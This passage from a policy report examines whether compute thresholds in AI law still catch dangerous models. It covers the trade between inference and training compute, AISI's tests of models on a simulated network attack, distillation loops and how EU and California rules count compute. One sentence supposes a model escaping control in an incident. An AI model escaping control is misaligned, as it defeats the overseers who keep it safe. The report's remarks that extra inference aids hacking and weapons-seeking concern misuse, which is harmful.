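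*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* looked at five techniques, including repeated sampling, chain of thought, and training a smaller model on more data. The tradeoff varied by technique. With repeated sampling, a developer could match AlphaCode, a DeepMind programming system, using a tenth of the training compute and about 30 times the inference compute. The paper's rule of thumb, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* later quoted, was that each technique saves around one order of magnitude of one kind of compute and requires somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. So one to two orders of magnitude of extra inference compute can replace about one of training compute. Combining techniques might save two or three orders of magnitude in total, but techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

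Inference can replace much more training compute on tasks where a program can easily check answers and failed attempts do no harm. Villalobos and Atkinson thought a developer could usefully increase inference compute on these tasks by six orders of magnitude and reduce training compute by three, though this two-for-one rate in orders of magnitude is no better than for other tasks. They expected few economically important tasks to qualify, but named as possible exceptions chip design and hacking, which is one of the dangers that compute thresholds are meant to address.

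How much training compute a developer can still replace with inference depends on how much inference the model already uses. In 2023, companies ran their models with little inference per question, which left plenty of room to add more. Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens by default, which uses up part of that room, although their training also lets them benefit from longer answers than older models could. In a later analysis, Epoch AI still described the trade as limited to a certain range, often a few orders of magnitude.

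### A check against public test results

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) is the most complete attempt to find these curves in recent data. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That limit would fail if extra inference could easily make a permitted model as capable as a prohibited one.

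Ruiloba Portilla took the scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and most of the training-compute figures from Epoch AI. He used four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME, Humanity's Last Exam (expert-written questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. He sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each. The averages rose with more tokens, but by less and less, until they levelled off. He then split the results by training compute into bands half an order of magnitude wide, from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

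To find an exchange rate, he compared how many tokens different groups of models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. The study reports this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude and repeats the figure as a headline result. But 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 would be a factor of 25. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, but the corrected one means that inference is a somewhat better substitute for training than the study concludes.

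The study's appendix shows that these token counts are totals for a whole benchmark run. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, so the averages are at most about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question. They are lower if the company asked each question several times, as it did with ten repeats for the 2025 AIME, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The ratio stays the same if every model had the same number of repeats. The study therefore compares models that answered in a few paragraphs with models that reasoned for several pages. It measures the trade between training and inference compute at the low end of the inference range, far below the multipliers of 10,000 and 100,000 in Ord's argument.

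The exchange rate is also less precise than one decimal place suggests. Two models from bands that start a factor of ten apart can differ in training compute by anything from about 3 to 32 times. Depending on where the models fell within their bands, a tenfold saving in training compute could have required between 0.8 and 2.3 orders of magnitude more inference. Counting tokens overstates the extra compute, because each token takes fewer FLOP on a model with fewer parameters. If a developer cuts parameters and data by the same factor, a tenfold saving in training compute leaves a model about a third of the size, and 14 times the tokens then take only about 4.5 times the FLOP.

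The target of 70% was also modest. Experts with doctorates score 65% on these questions, and by October 2026 the best model in Artificial Analysis's ranking scored 96.3%. Even if extra inference can replace training compute at 70%, it may not do so at the level of the most capable models, where the concern about danger is greatest. On the long-document test, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP to reach the same score, which at least suggests a similar rate of exchange between training and inference.

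#### Two models from one family

Each of those averages mixes models from different companies and dates, so better training methods could explain some of the differences. Ruiloba Portilla also compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute, 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP against 5.5 × 10^23. The two fall on either side of MIRI's proposed limit.

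The larger model scored higher at every token budget. To measure how much each model gained from extra inference, he divided the rise in score between low and high reasoning effort by the increase in the logarithm of tokens used. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally gained more on harder benchmarks.

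These ratios can exaggerate the difference, because the ratio becomes very large when the small model gains almost nothing, and each slope rests on only two points. The pattern still matters for thresholds, because if the larger model pulls further ahead on hard tasks as both use more inference, extra inference doesn't close the gap on those tasks. The study concludes that inference replaces training "most effectively on harder, longer-horizon tasks", but its slopes indicate that replacement worked best on easier tasks, where the smaller model could catch up.

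#### Diminishing returns over time

A permanent plateau would protect thresholds better than a temporary one. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by half-year of release and found diminishing returns in every period. Later models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks they reached their best scores at larger token counts. The rate of gain per token showed no consistent trend. He concluded that a given amount of training compute limits how much inference can add, and that thresholds remain useful.

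The data support a weaker conclusion because the curves connect different models rather than one model at increasing budgets. If the models that use the most tokens are inefficient, the average at that end falls, even though each model might improve with more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that results are sparse, that the training figures for most closed models are estimates, and that the benchmarks lean towards science and questions with checkable answers. He also leaves out repeated sampling followed by selection, which is a serious gap because Villalobos and Atkinson had found the largest trade between training and inference compute when repeated sampling was combined with a good checker.

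### Long tasks and budgets of 100 million tokens

A cyberattack or a software project can take a skilled person days, and agents attempting such tasks use far more tokens than a model answering an exam question. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far these agents get with very large token budgets. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

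In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes that no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would have suggested that none of them could complete it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results apply to weakly protected targets.

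Whether performance plateaued depended on the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) analysed these runs together with six other benchmarks. It counted a curve as flat if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point at the rate of improvement seen over the last doubling. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off early, and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score.

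This test of flatness is strict, because with five runs of 32 steps each, one more completed step in one run during the second half of the budget would have counted as growth. Mythos Preview's plateau partly reflects the 32-step limit, since a run that has completed every step can't gain any more. In its May post, AISI expected recent models to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

Results varied even more on other benchmarks. The table shows the average gain when McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from the top of its usual range to their own limit. The models date from April 2025 to April 2026.

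| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain (points) | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1 of 6 without feedback, 2 of 6 with it |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 6 of 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed |
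| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0 of 6 |
| Short cyber tasks | Limit of 50 million | Not given | 10 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Limit of 100 million | Not given | 3 of 5 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the budget rose only 1.4-fold. HealthBench shows the clearest plateau, where more than 600 times the usual budget added almost nothing to the score. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied greatly between models. AISI attributes the differences to how well an agent can check its own work.

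*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found firmer limits when it tested ten leading models on a broad range of agent tasks. Letting the models work for longer improved their results only up to a point, and making separate attempts helped less than it could have because the models were poor at choosing the correct one. The tests excluded methods that summarize earlier work so that an agent can continue after filling its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. AISI's agents used such a method, which may explain why they kept improving for longer.

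In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) asked at what point an agent would do better to start again. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up code, where every submission gets a numerical score. They compared the best solutions at different budgets using Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

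Independent attempts provide a natural yardstick. Suppose one group contains n attempts and another m, all equally likely to produce the best solution. The best one comes from the first group with probability n/(n + m), which is odds of n to m. Hence:

Elo lead = 400 × log10(n/m)

Ten times as many attempts are worth 400 points, whatever the problem. All four agents were still improving at 100 million tokens. Several at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, because they could build on their earlier work. By the end, all four were gaining less than that in the combined results, so a fresh start would have been a better use of the tokens. On one packing problem, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355.

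The ratings depend only on which solution is better, so they can rise steadily while the underlying scores barely improve. Liu and colleagues therefore show that progress slows but continues, but they don't show that the later improvements are large enough to matter.

These experiments show how much extra inference can help on long tasks, but none provides an exchange rate between inference and training compute. AISI estimates the length, in human working time, of cyber tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months as new models came out. At that pace, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so using 20 times the tokens had roughly the same effect as a year of progress. That progress comes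 from better methods and data as well as more training compute, so the gain can't be converted into training FLOP.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that models released before November 2025 gained less from larger budgets, while newer ones could use 10 to 50 times the typical budget. Extra inference therefore widened the gap between model generations, which makes it harder to match a leading model by running an old one for longer. But a new model trained below a threshold with the latest methods may make much better use of inference than an old one trained with the same compute.

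### Paying once or paying every time

Even where inference can replace training, it may not be worth the cost. A developer pays for training once, but pays for extra inference every time someone uses the model. The saving lasts for a limited number of uses:

break-even number of uses = training FLOP saved ÷ extra inference FLOP per use

The model in the first section has 100 billion parameters and took 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Suppose a competitor trains a smaller model with a tenth of that compute, saving 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and matches the larger model's performance by using more inference on every task. Suppose also that the larger model uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer and 2 × 10^18 for a job of ten million tokens. The table shows three multipliers for the smaller model's inference FLOP. The first and last are the ends of Villalobos and Atkinson's range, and the middle one,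 27, follows from Ord's factor of 0.7. The example ignores the extra compute needed for long contexts and for checking answers.

| Inference multiplier | 1,000-token answers before the saving is gone | Time at 1 billion answers a day | Ten-million-token jobs before the saving is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 billion | 5 days | 510,000 |
| 27 | 1.8 billion | 42 hours | 180,000 |
| 100 | 460 million | 11 hours | 46,000 |

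If 100 million people each asked ten questions a day, a service would have to give a billion answers a day. At that volume, the extra inference would use up the whole saving within a week, and the smaller model would use more compute every day after that. For someone with 100 long jobs, the extra inference would use up only about 0.2% of the saving, even with the multiplier of 100.

Comparing prices instead of FLOP gives a similar result. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^25 FLOP of training at about $7 million, so training with a tenth of the compute saves about $6.3 million. AISI's cyber runs, each limited to 50 million tokens, cost around $10 on average and at most $60. If the model trained with less compute needed ten times as much inference, the average run would cost $90 more, and the saving would cover the extra cost of about 70,000 runs. The FLOP calculation gives about 100,000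 for runs of that length.

Villalobos and Atkinson thought a more extreme trade was possible when answers are easy to check, with a developer cutting training compute by a factor of a thousand and multiplying inference by a million. The extra inference would use up the compute saved in training after only about 50,000 short answers. That is far too few for a public chatbot, but ample for someone looking for a few dozen working exploits.

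Commercial developers have good reason to make the opposite trade and train smaller models for longer. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the size of models, relative to the size that would make best use of their training compute, has roughly halved every 15 months. Training smaller models for longer takes more compute to reach a given level of ability, so a widely used model is more likely to cross a threshold.

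Falling prices make heavy inference affordable to more people. Epoch AI accepts that developers can't spread inference costs over many uses as they can training costs, but notes that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running Artificial Analysis's main set of tests at a given score falls by a median factor of 73 a year. This figure is uncertain, because a weighted average gave a factor of 32,000, which dropped to 27 when he excluded the scores most affected by the expensive o1. Some of the decline also comes from better-trained models rather than cheaper computation.

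Someone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one pays only for inference. In his October 2025 version, Ord gives the example of someone seeking information needed to acquire chemical or biological weapons, who needs high performance on only a few tasks. Inference scaling increases the number of models that could provide that information. Such a person may still fail if the model's performance levels off below what the task requires, or if they cannot recognise a correct answer.

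## What if the inference happens inside the training process?

Developers also run models to write solutions, essays or whole programming sessions, which they use to train other models. The gains end up in the newly trained models' parameters, so users can benefit without paying for long answers. This inference also has a different legal status from the inference that customers buy, because it happens before release and can count as training compute.

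### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, as in DeepSeek's training of R1, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training software updates the parameters. Writing the attempts is ordinary inference, and so is scoring them with a model. With the rules of thumb from the first section:

generation FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens written

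update FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens trained on

Generation takes a quarter of the total compute if the software trains once on every token the model writes, and about three quarters if the software discards nine attempts out of ten.

Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens, used 6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. That is about a fifth of the compute DeepSeek had used to pre-train the base model. The FLOP estimate is consistent with the token count, since the model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and at 8 FLOP per parameter per token, 8 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12 is 5.9 × 10^23.

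Reinforcement learning takes more chip time per FLOP than pre-training. The model has to write each attempt one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. Under those assumptions, a FLOP of reinforcement learning takes about twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pre-training and costs about twice as much.

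Preparing the exercises takes inference too. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, had models generate entire practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, according to an article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind policy staff. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, uses earlier versions of its Composer model to set up and check the training environments for later ones.

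### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is training text that a model has written. In mathematics and programming, a developer can have a reasoning model write many proofs and programs, test them, and add the best to the next model's pre-training data. Ord suggests something similar could work for essays, with a model drafting, editing and grading them at length. A model could also read through human writing and discard the poor material.

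Developers want such data because good text is scarce. Ord cites an estimate that the internet holds about 30 times as much unused text as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4, but much of it is low quality. He also cites court documents suggesting that Meta used a pirated library of books because it could not reach GPT-4's level without them.

This inference can take a substantial amount of compute. Microsoft used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to generate synthetic data for phi-4, a small model known for its heavy use of such data. Generating it took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget.

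In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student may train on text the teacher generated, or on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to generate training data with it, and to train the student. Generating the data takes 2 FLOP per teacher parameter for each token, and training the student takes 6 FLOP per student parameter for each token. If the student trains once on everything the teacher writes, generating the data takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student.

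A student model can therefore become a good reasoner with very little reinforcement learning of its own. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10^20 FLOP for reinforcement learning, under 0.01% of its pre-training compute, and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10^23, under 1%. Phi-4-reasoning had first trained on chains of reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra on chains from DeepSeek-R1, so much of the compute behind their abilities was used to train other companies' models.

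### Ord's loop

Ord's first argument was that users could run a below-threshold model for longer. His second is that a developer could distill models repeatedly. The developer gives a model extra inference so that it performs better than usual, then trains a successor to reach the same answers without the extra inference. It then repeats the process with the successor. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

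The precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind described in 2017. It began with a neural network with random parameters. Given a board position, the network predicted which moves a skilled player would choose and how likely the player was to win. DeepMind amplified the network with a tree search, which called it thousands of times to look many moves ahead. Two copies of the amplified player then played 25,000 games against each other. Training moved the network's move predictions closer to the moves the search had chosen, and its estimates of who would win closer to the results of the games. The improved network then guided the next search, which produced better games to learn from.

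After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds of the loop. Its Elo rating was then 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network still played at 3,055, the level of a professional. The version with search was rated 2,130 points higher, which implies odds of about 200,000 to one in its favour. The loop had put a lot of skill into the network, but the best play still depended on inference during the game.

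For language models, Ord imagines starting with something like GPT-4o, letting it reason at length as o1 does, training a successor to give equally good answers immediately, and repeating the process. Each round might take much less time than a new pre-training run. But progress could stall if a successor fails to absorb most of what its predecessor could do with extra inference, if each successor needs to be larger, or if the rounds take too long. The engineering could also take years, and the method may work only in fields such as mathematics and programming. In Go, the rules determine the winner, so the training signal never degrades, whereas errors in a model's judgement of essays or research plans could build up from round to round. In October 2025, Ord noted that no laboratory had visibly made the method work for language models, which he saw as a reason for doubt.

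However, ordinary reinforcement learning already contains a small version of the loop. If a model solves a certain kind of problem on a quarter of its attempts, it will produce at least one correct solution in sixteen attempts 99% of the time, and a reliable checker can identify it. Training on the successful attempts then raises the chance that a single attempt will succeed. Ord also mentions reports that OpenAI trained o3 on data from many runs of o1.

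Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of the loop in public data and found only indirect ones. The trends towards smaller, longer-trained models and cheaper inference make it less expensive to produce reasoning for a successor to learn from. But a company that only wanted to serve customers cheaply would make the same choices, so the trends show that the loop has become affordable, not that anyone is running it. Epoch AI attributes part of the fall in prices to distillation, in which small models learn to imitate the reasoning of large ones. It estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, far below Ruiloba Portilla's median of 73, and suspects that benchmarks overstate the ability of distilled models, which seem more brittle in other uses.

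There may also be a limit to how small the models can get. Ruiloba Portilla cites research by Huang and colleagues, who found a size below which a model can't learn rare and complex tasks however much data it sees, because common tasks take up all its capacity. A loop that keeps producing successors of the same size could run into this limit.

If the loop works, Ord expects governments to know less about the best models. The inference would count towards the European threshold, but the duties apply only to models a company places on the EU market, so a developer could take a model through many rounds in-house before having to tell EU regulators anything.

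### Pre-training's shrinking share

When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's article with Google DeepMind staff. Pre-training also produced the largest gains. Ord writes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came largely from a millionfold increase in pre-training.

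Reasoning models raised reinforcement learning's share of training compute. OpenAI indicated that it trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, and o3 came four months after o1. The tenfold figure almost certainly refers to the reinforcement learning stage. In its 2025 forecast, Epoch AI pointed out that this pace could not last. Starting from DeepSeek-R1's 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenfold increase every four months reaches 10^26 FLOP in about nine months, the size of the largest complete training runs at the time. After that, reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total training compute, around fourfold a year. Epoch AI also thought that developers might run short of suitable problems sooner, or find that the skills did not carry over to fields where answers are hard to check.

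At least one company soon reached the predicted point where reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pre-training. xAI reportedly did so with Grok 4, released in July 2025. Ord puts the post-training at about 10^26 FLOP and notes that it did not seem to improve the model much.

#### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each of OpenAI's whole-numbered GPT models had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend. Instead, it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released months earlier, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including programming.

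Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this with round numbers. Before reasoning models, a developer might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer could reach the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI treats this tenfold saving in pre-training as a rough estimate, because the data are limited and the saving varies across benchmarks.

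OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks it didn't have enough time, training problems or compute for experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming at the time. Total research compute still rose, with OpenAI's projected spending on it growing from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore expected the dip in training compute to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5.

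#### Estimates from 2026

Most developers keep secret how they divide their training compute, but Cursor has disclosed that 85% of the compute in its Composer 2.5 model went into further training and reinforcement learning on top of an open-weight base model. Cursor's own training therefore took more than five times as much compute as the base. The figure combines reinforcement learning with other further training, and a company that starts from someone else's model and specialises in programming will naturally have a high share. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) also credited the major gains of the preceding months to increased reinforcement learning, though it noted that developers were still refining pre-training.

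On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some considerably less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He later clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). If reinforcement learning compute had kept growing at the pace between o1 and o3, it alone would have passed 10^28 FLOP by the middle of 2026. The slowdown that Epoch AI predicted must therefore have reached these models, and at a lower total than the forecast implied.

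### How much a FLOP of reinforcement learning is worth

A threshold counts all FLOP equally, but Epoch AI's article with Google DeepMind staff argues that some are more useful than others. OpenAI's o1, at its high setting, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and 95% on the hardest MATH problems, while GPT-4o scored 48% and 50%. If o1 was built on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI guesses, the extra training probably took less than 10% of the pre-training compute, and the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference. Some of the gain came from o1's longer answers, so the extra training compute doesn't account for all of it.

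Ord has argued that the returns to scaling reinforcement learning are poor. In the two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the second slope is roughly half the first, he concluded that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. (The scores as quoted give a factor nearer 4,000.) Epoch AI replied that the graphs have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. It also cited a much smaller experiment in which a newer training method raised performance more than twice as fast as the one DeepSeek had used.

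Diminishing returns help reconcile the two views. A small amount of reinforcement learning greatly improves a model by teaching it to use long chains of thought, and further increases help less. Adding 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning to a model that has had none may change its abilities completely, while Grok 4's 10^26 FLOP seems to have improved it much less per FLOP, so no fixed weight for reinforcement learning would be right for both.

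### What the law counts

An annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines says that, when assessing whether a model poses systemic risk, developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to its capabilities. This includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. The annex doesn't name reinforcement learning, but the compute used to update the model clearly falls under the rule, and the attempts the model generates during training are hard to distinguish from private synthetic data.

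The Commission also lets developers leave out the compute used to generate public synthetic data, since they may be unable to tell that data from other public text. They can leave out safety testing, which doesn't add to a model's capabilities, and failed experiments, which add to them only through what the staff learned. They can also leave out the compute used to train a teacher model or a reward model, although both can add a great deal to a model's capabilities.

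California's SB 53 has a shorter rule that adds only fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

| Use of compute | European guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning | Included under the general rule | Included by name |
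| Private synthetic data, with discarded samples | Included | Not mentioned |
| Public synthetic data | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Left out | Not mentioned |

Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, is above California's threshold, but pre-training alone would be below it. The same would be true of the European threshold if each stage used a tenth as much compute.

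Counting the attempts as well as the updates can determine whether the total exceeds 10^26 FLOP. If the software trains on everything the model writes, the updates take three quarters of the reinforcement learning compute, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the total exceeds 10^26 even without the attempts. But if it trains on only one attempt in five, the updates take about 0.75 × 10^25. A developer that left out the attempts would then calculate a total of 9.75 × 10^25 and conclude that the law did not apply. SB 53 includes compute "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers the attempts, but it has no equivalent of the Commission's example about discarded samples.

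Any measure taken from pre-training alone has the same weakness. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories base voluntary limits partly on pre-training loss. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

#### Teachers, successors and experiments

For a developer running Ord's loop, the European count could depend on whether each model starts from its predecessor's parameters. If it does, the Commission includes the compute that produced those parameters. The Commission does not count the earlier model's training compute if a new model is trained from scratch on the earlier one's outputs. Suppose each round takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP for generating data and training. If each model inherits its predecessor's parameters, the total passes the 10^25 threshold in the third round, but if each starts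 from scratch, every model counts for only 4 × 10^24, however many rounds came before it. Starting from scratch wastes compute, which makes this route less appealing, but the most capable model in the series could still be below the threshold.

Distillation across companies is even harder to count. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's report that the Chinese company MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. In principle the Commission's rule covers the inference used to generate private data of this kind, but the student's developer doesn't know how large the teacher is. Knowing would hardly change the total, because even if each exchange ran to 10,000 tokens and Claude used a trillion parameters for every token, the inference would come to 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 3% of the European threshold. The exchanges are valuable because of the compute that went into training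 Claude, which neither law adds to the student's total.

Both laws also exclude most of what a developer spends on research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai, and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of money, and experiments use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP. Leaving experiments out is reasonable for describing one model, but a rival who learns which methods worked can reach the same abilities without repeating the experiments.

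### What better counting can fix

Reinforcement learning and private synthetic data fit the existing thresholds well, because the developer performs the computation before release, on chips whose use it already records. The EU requires developers to count both, and the American states could remove most of the doubt about what counts by adopting the Commission's rule on discarded samples. As these stages use more compute, more models will cross the thresholds. Published tallies may lag behind, because Epoch AI's estimates include pre-training and post-training but not synthetic data, so they will sometimes be lower than the figure a developer must report to the Commission.

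Counting a teacher's training compute would be harder to do sensibly. A small student's total would include all of a large teacher's training compute, even if the student had learned only to summarise emails, and a regulator would have to decide how many generations back to go. Epoch AI and its co-authors doubt that raising or lowering the threshold would be enough, since nobody yet understands well how different uses of compute combine to produce capabilities. Like Heim and Koessler, they still see a role for training compute as a first filter.

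An accurate count of training compute also doesn't reflect gains from methods that get more ability out of each FLOP. Anthropic's totals already include reinforcement learning, and most of its 2026 models are below 10^26 FLOP.

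## Do the thresholds still catch the most dangerous models?

By Sam McCandlish's account, the American thresholds missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that had advanced the frontier. He credits better algorithms.

A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but catches more harmless ones. How many harmless models a law can reasonably catch depends on what it requires of their developers. A law that requires only a transparency report can set its threshold low, because the report costs a large company little. MIRI's proposed agreement would prohibit all training above its limit, including the training of harmless models.

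California's SB 53 applies its 10^26 FLOP threshold twice, first to developers and then to individual models. McCandlish's word "most" suggests that Anthropic has trained at least one model above the threshold, which is enough to bring the company under the law. But the duties to publish a transparency report and to report incidents cover only frontier models, meaning those above the threshold. If Anthropic trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the law would not require it to publish a transparency report for that model, or to report an incident in which the model escaped control and someone died. The public loses little for now because Anthropic voluntarily publishes long system cards for its models, but it could stop doing so.

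It is less clear whether a model exceeds the European threshold of 10^25, because a figure below 10^26 could be on either side of it. The Commission can also designate a model below its threshold, which no American state can do.

### Two figures for the frontier

A few days earlier, on 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had given a much higher estimate. He was criticising a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which Anthropic favours. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said this was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. If his estimate is right, every leading model would be well above the American thresholds.

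The two statements are compatible if other companies train much larger models than Anthropic does, or if the few Claude models that McCandlish left out are very large. Neither man gave enough detail to show whether either is true. McCandlish did not name the models or give a figure for any of them, and the report of Sacks's remarks includes no model names and no source or method for the 10^27 figure. If computation has kept getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cited, training a model with 10^27 FLOP would now cost roughly $320 million in chip rental, which the largest developers can afford.

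Both men also have a stake in the answer. McCandlish's company, which wants a threshold of 10^25, benefits from showing that 10^26 is too high, and an opponent of the lower figure benefits from showing that 10^25 is far below the frontier. Still, McCandlish has direct knowledge of his company's training runs, and his claim is easier to satisfy. If even one frontier model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the American thresholds have missed it, however much compute its competitors used.

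Sacks was mainly concerned that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover less capable models. He argued that it would impose costs on the small firms and independent developers who build them, and that well-funded laboratories could absorb those costs more easily. At the estimated price, 10^25 FLOP would now cost only about $3 million, which gives his argument some support. But a law can spare small companies without raising the compute threshold, as California's revenue test does.

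### How better algorithms age a fixed line

Researchers call the improvement McCandlish describes "algorithmic progress". It includes better model designs, better selection of training data and better ways of adjusting the parameters. They usually measure it by how quickly it reduces the training compute needed for a given level of performance.

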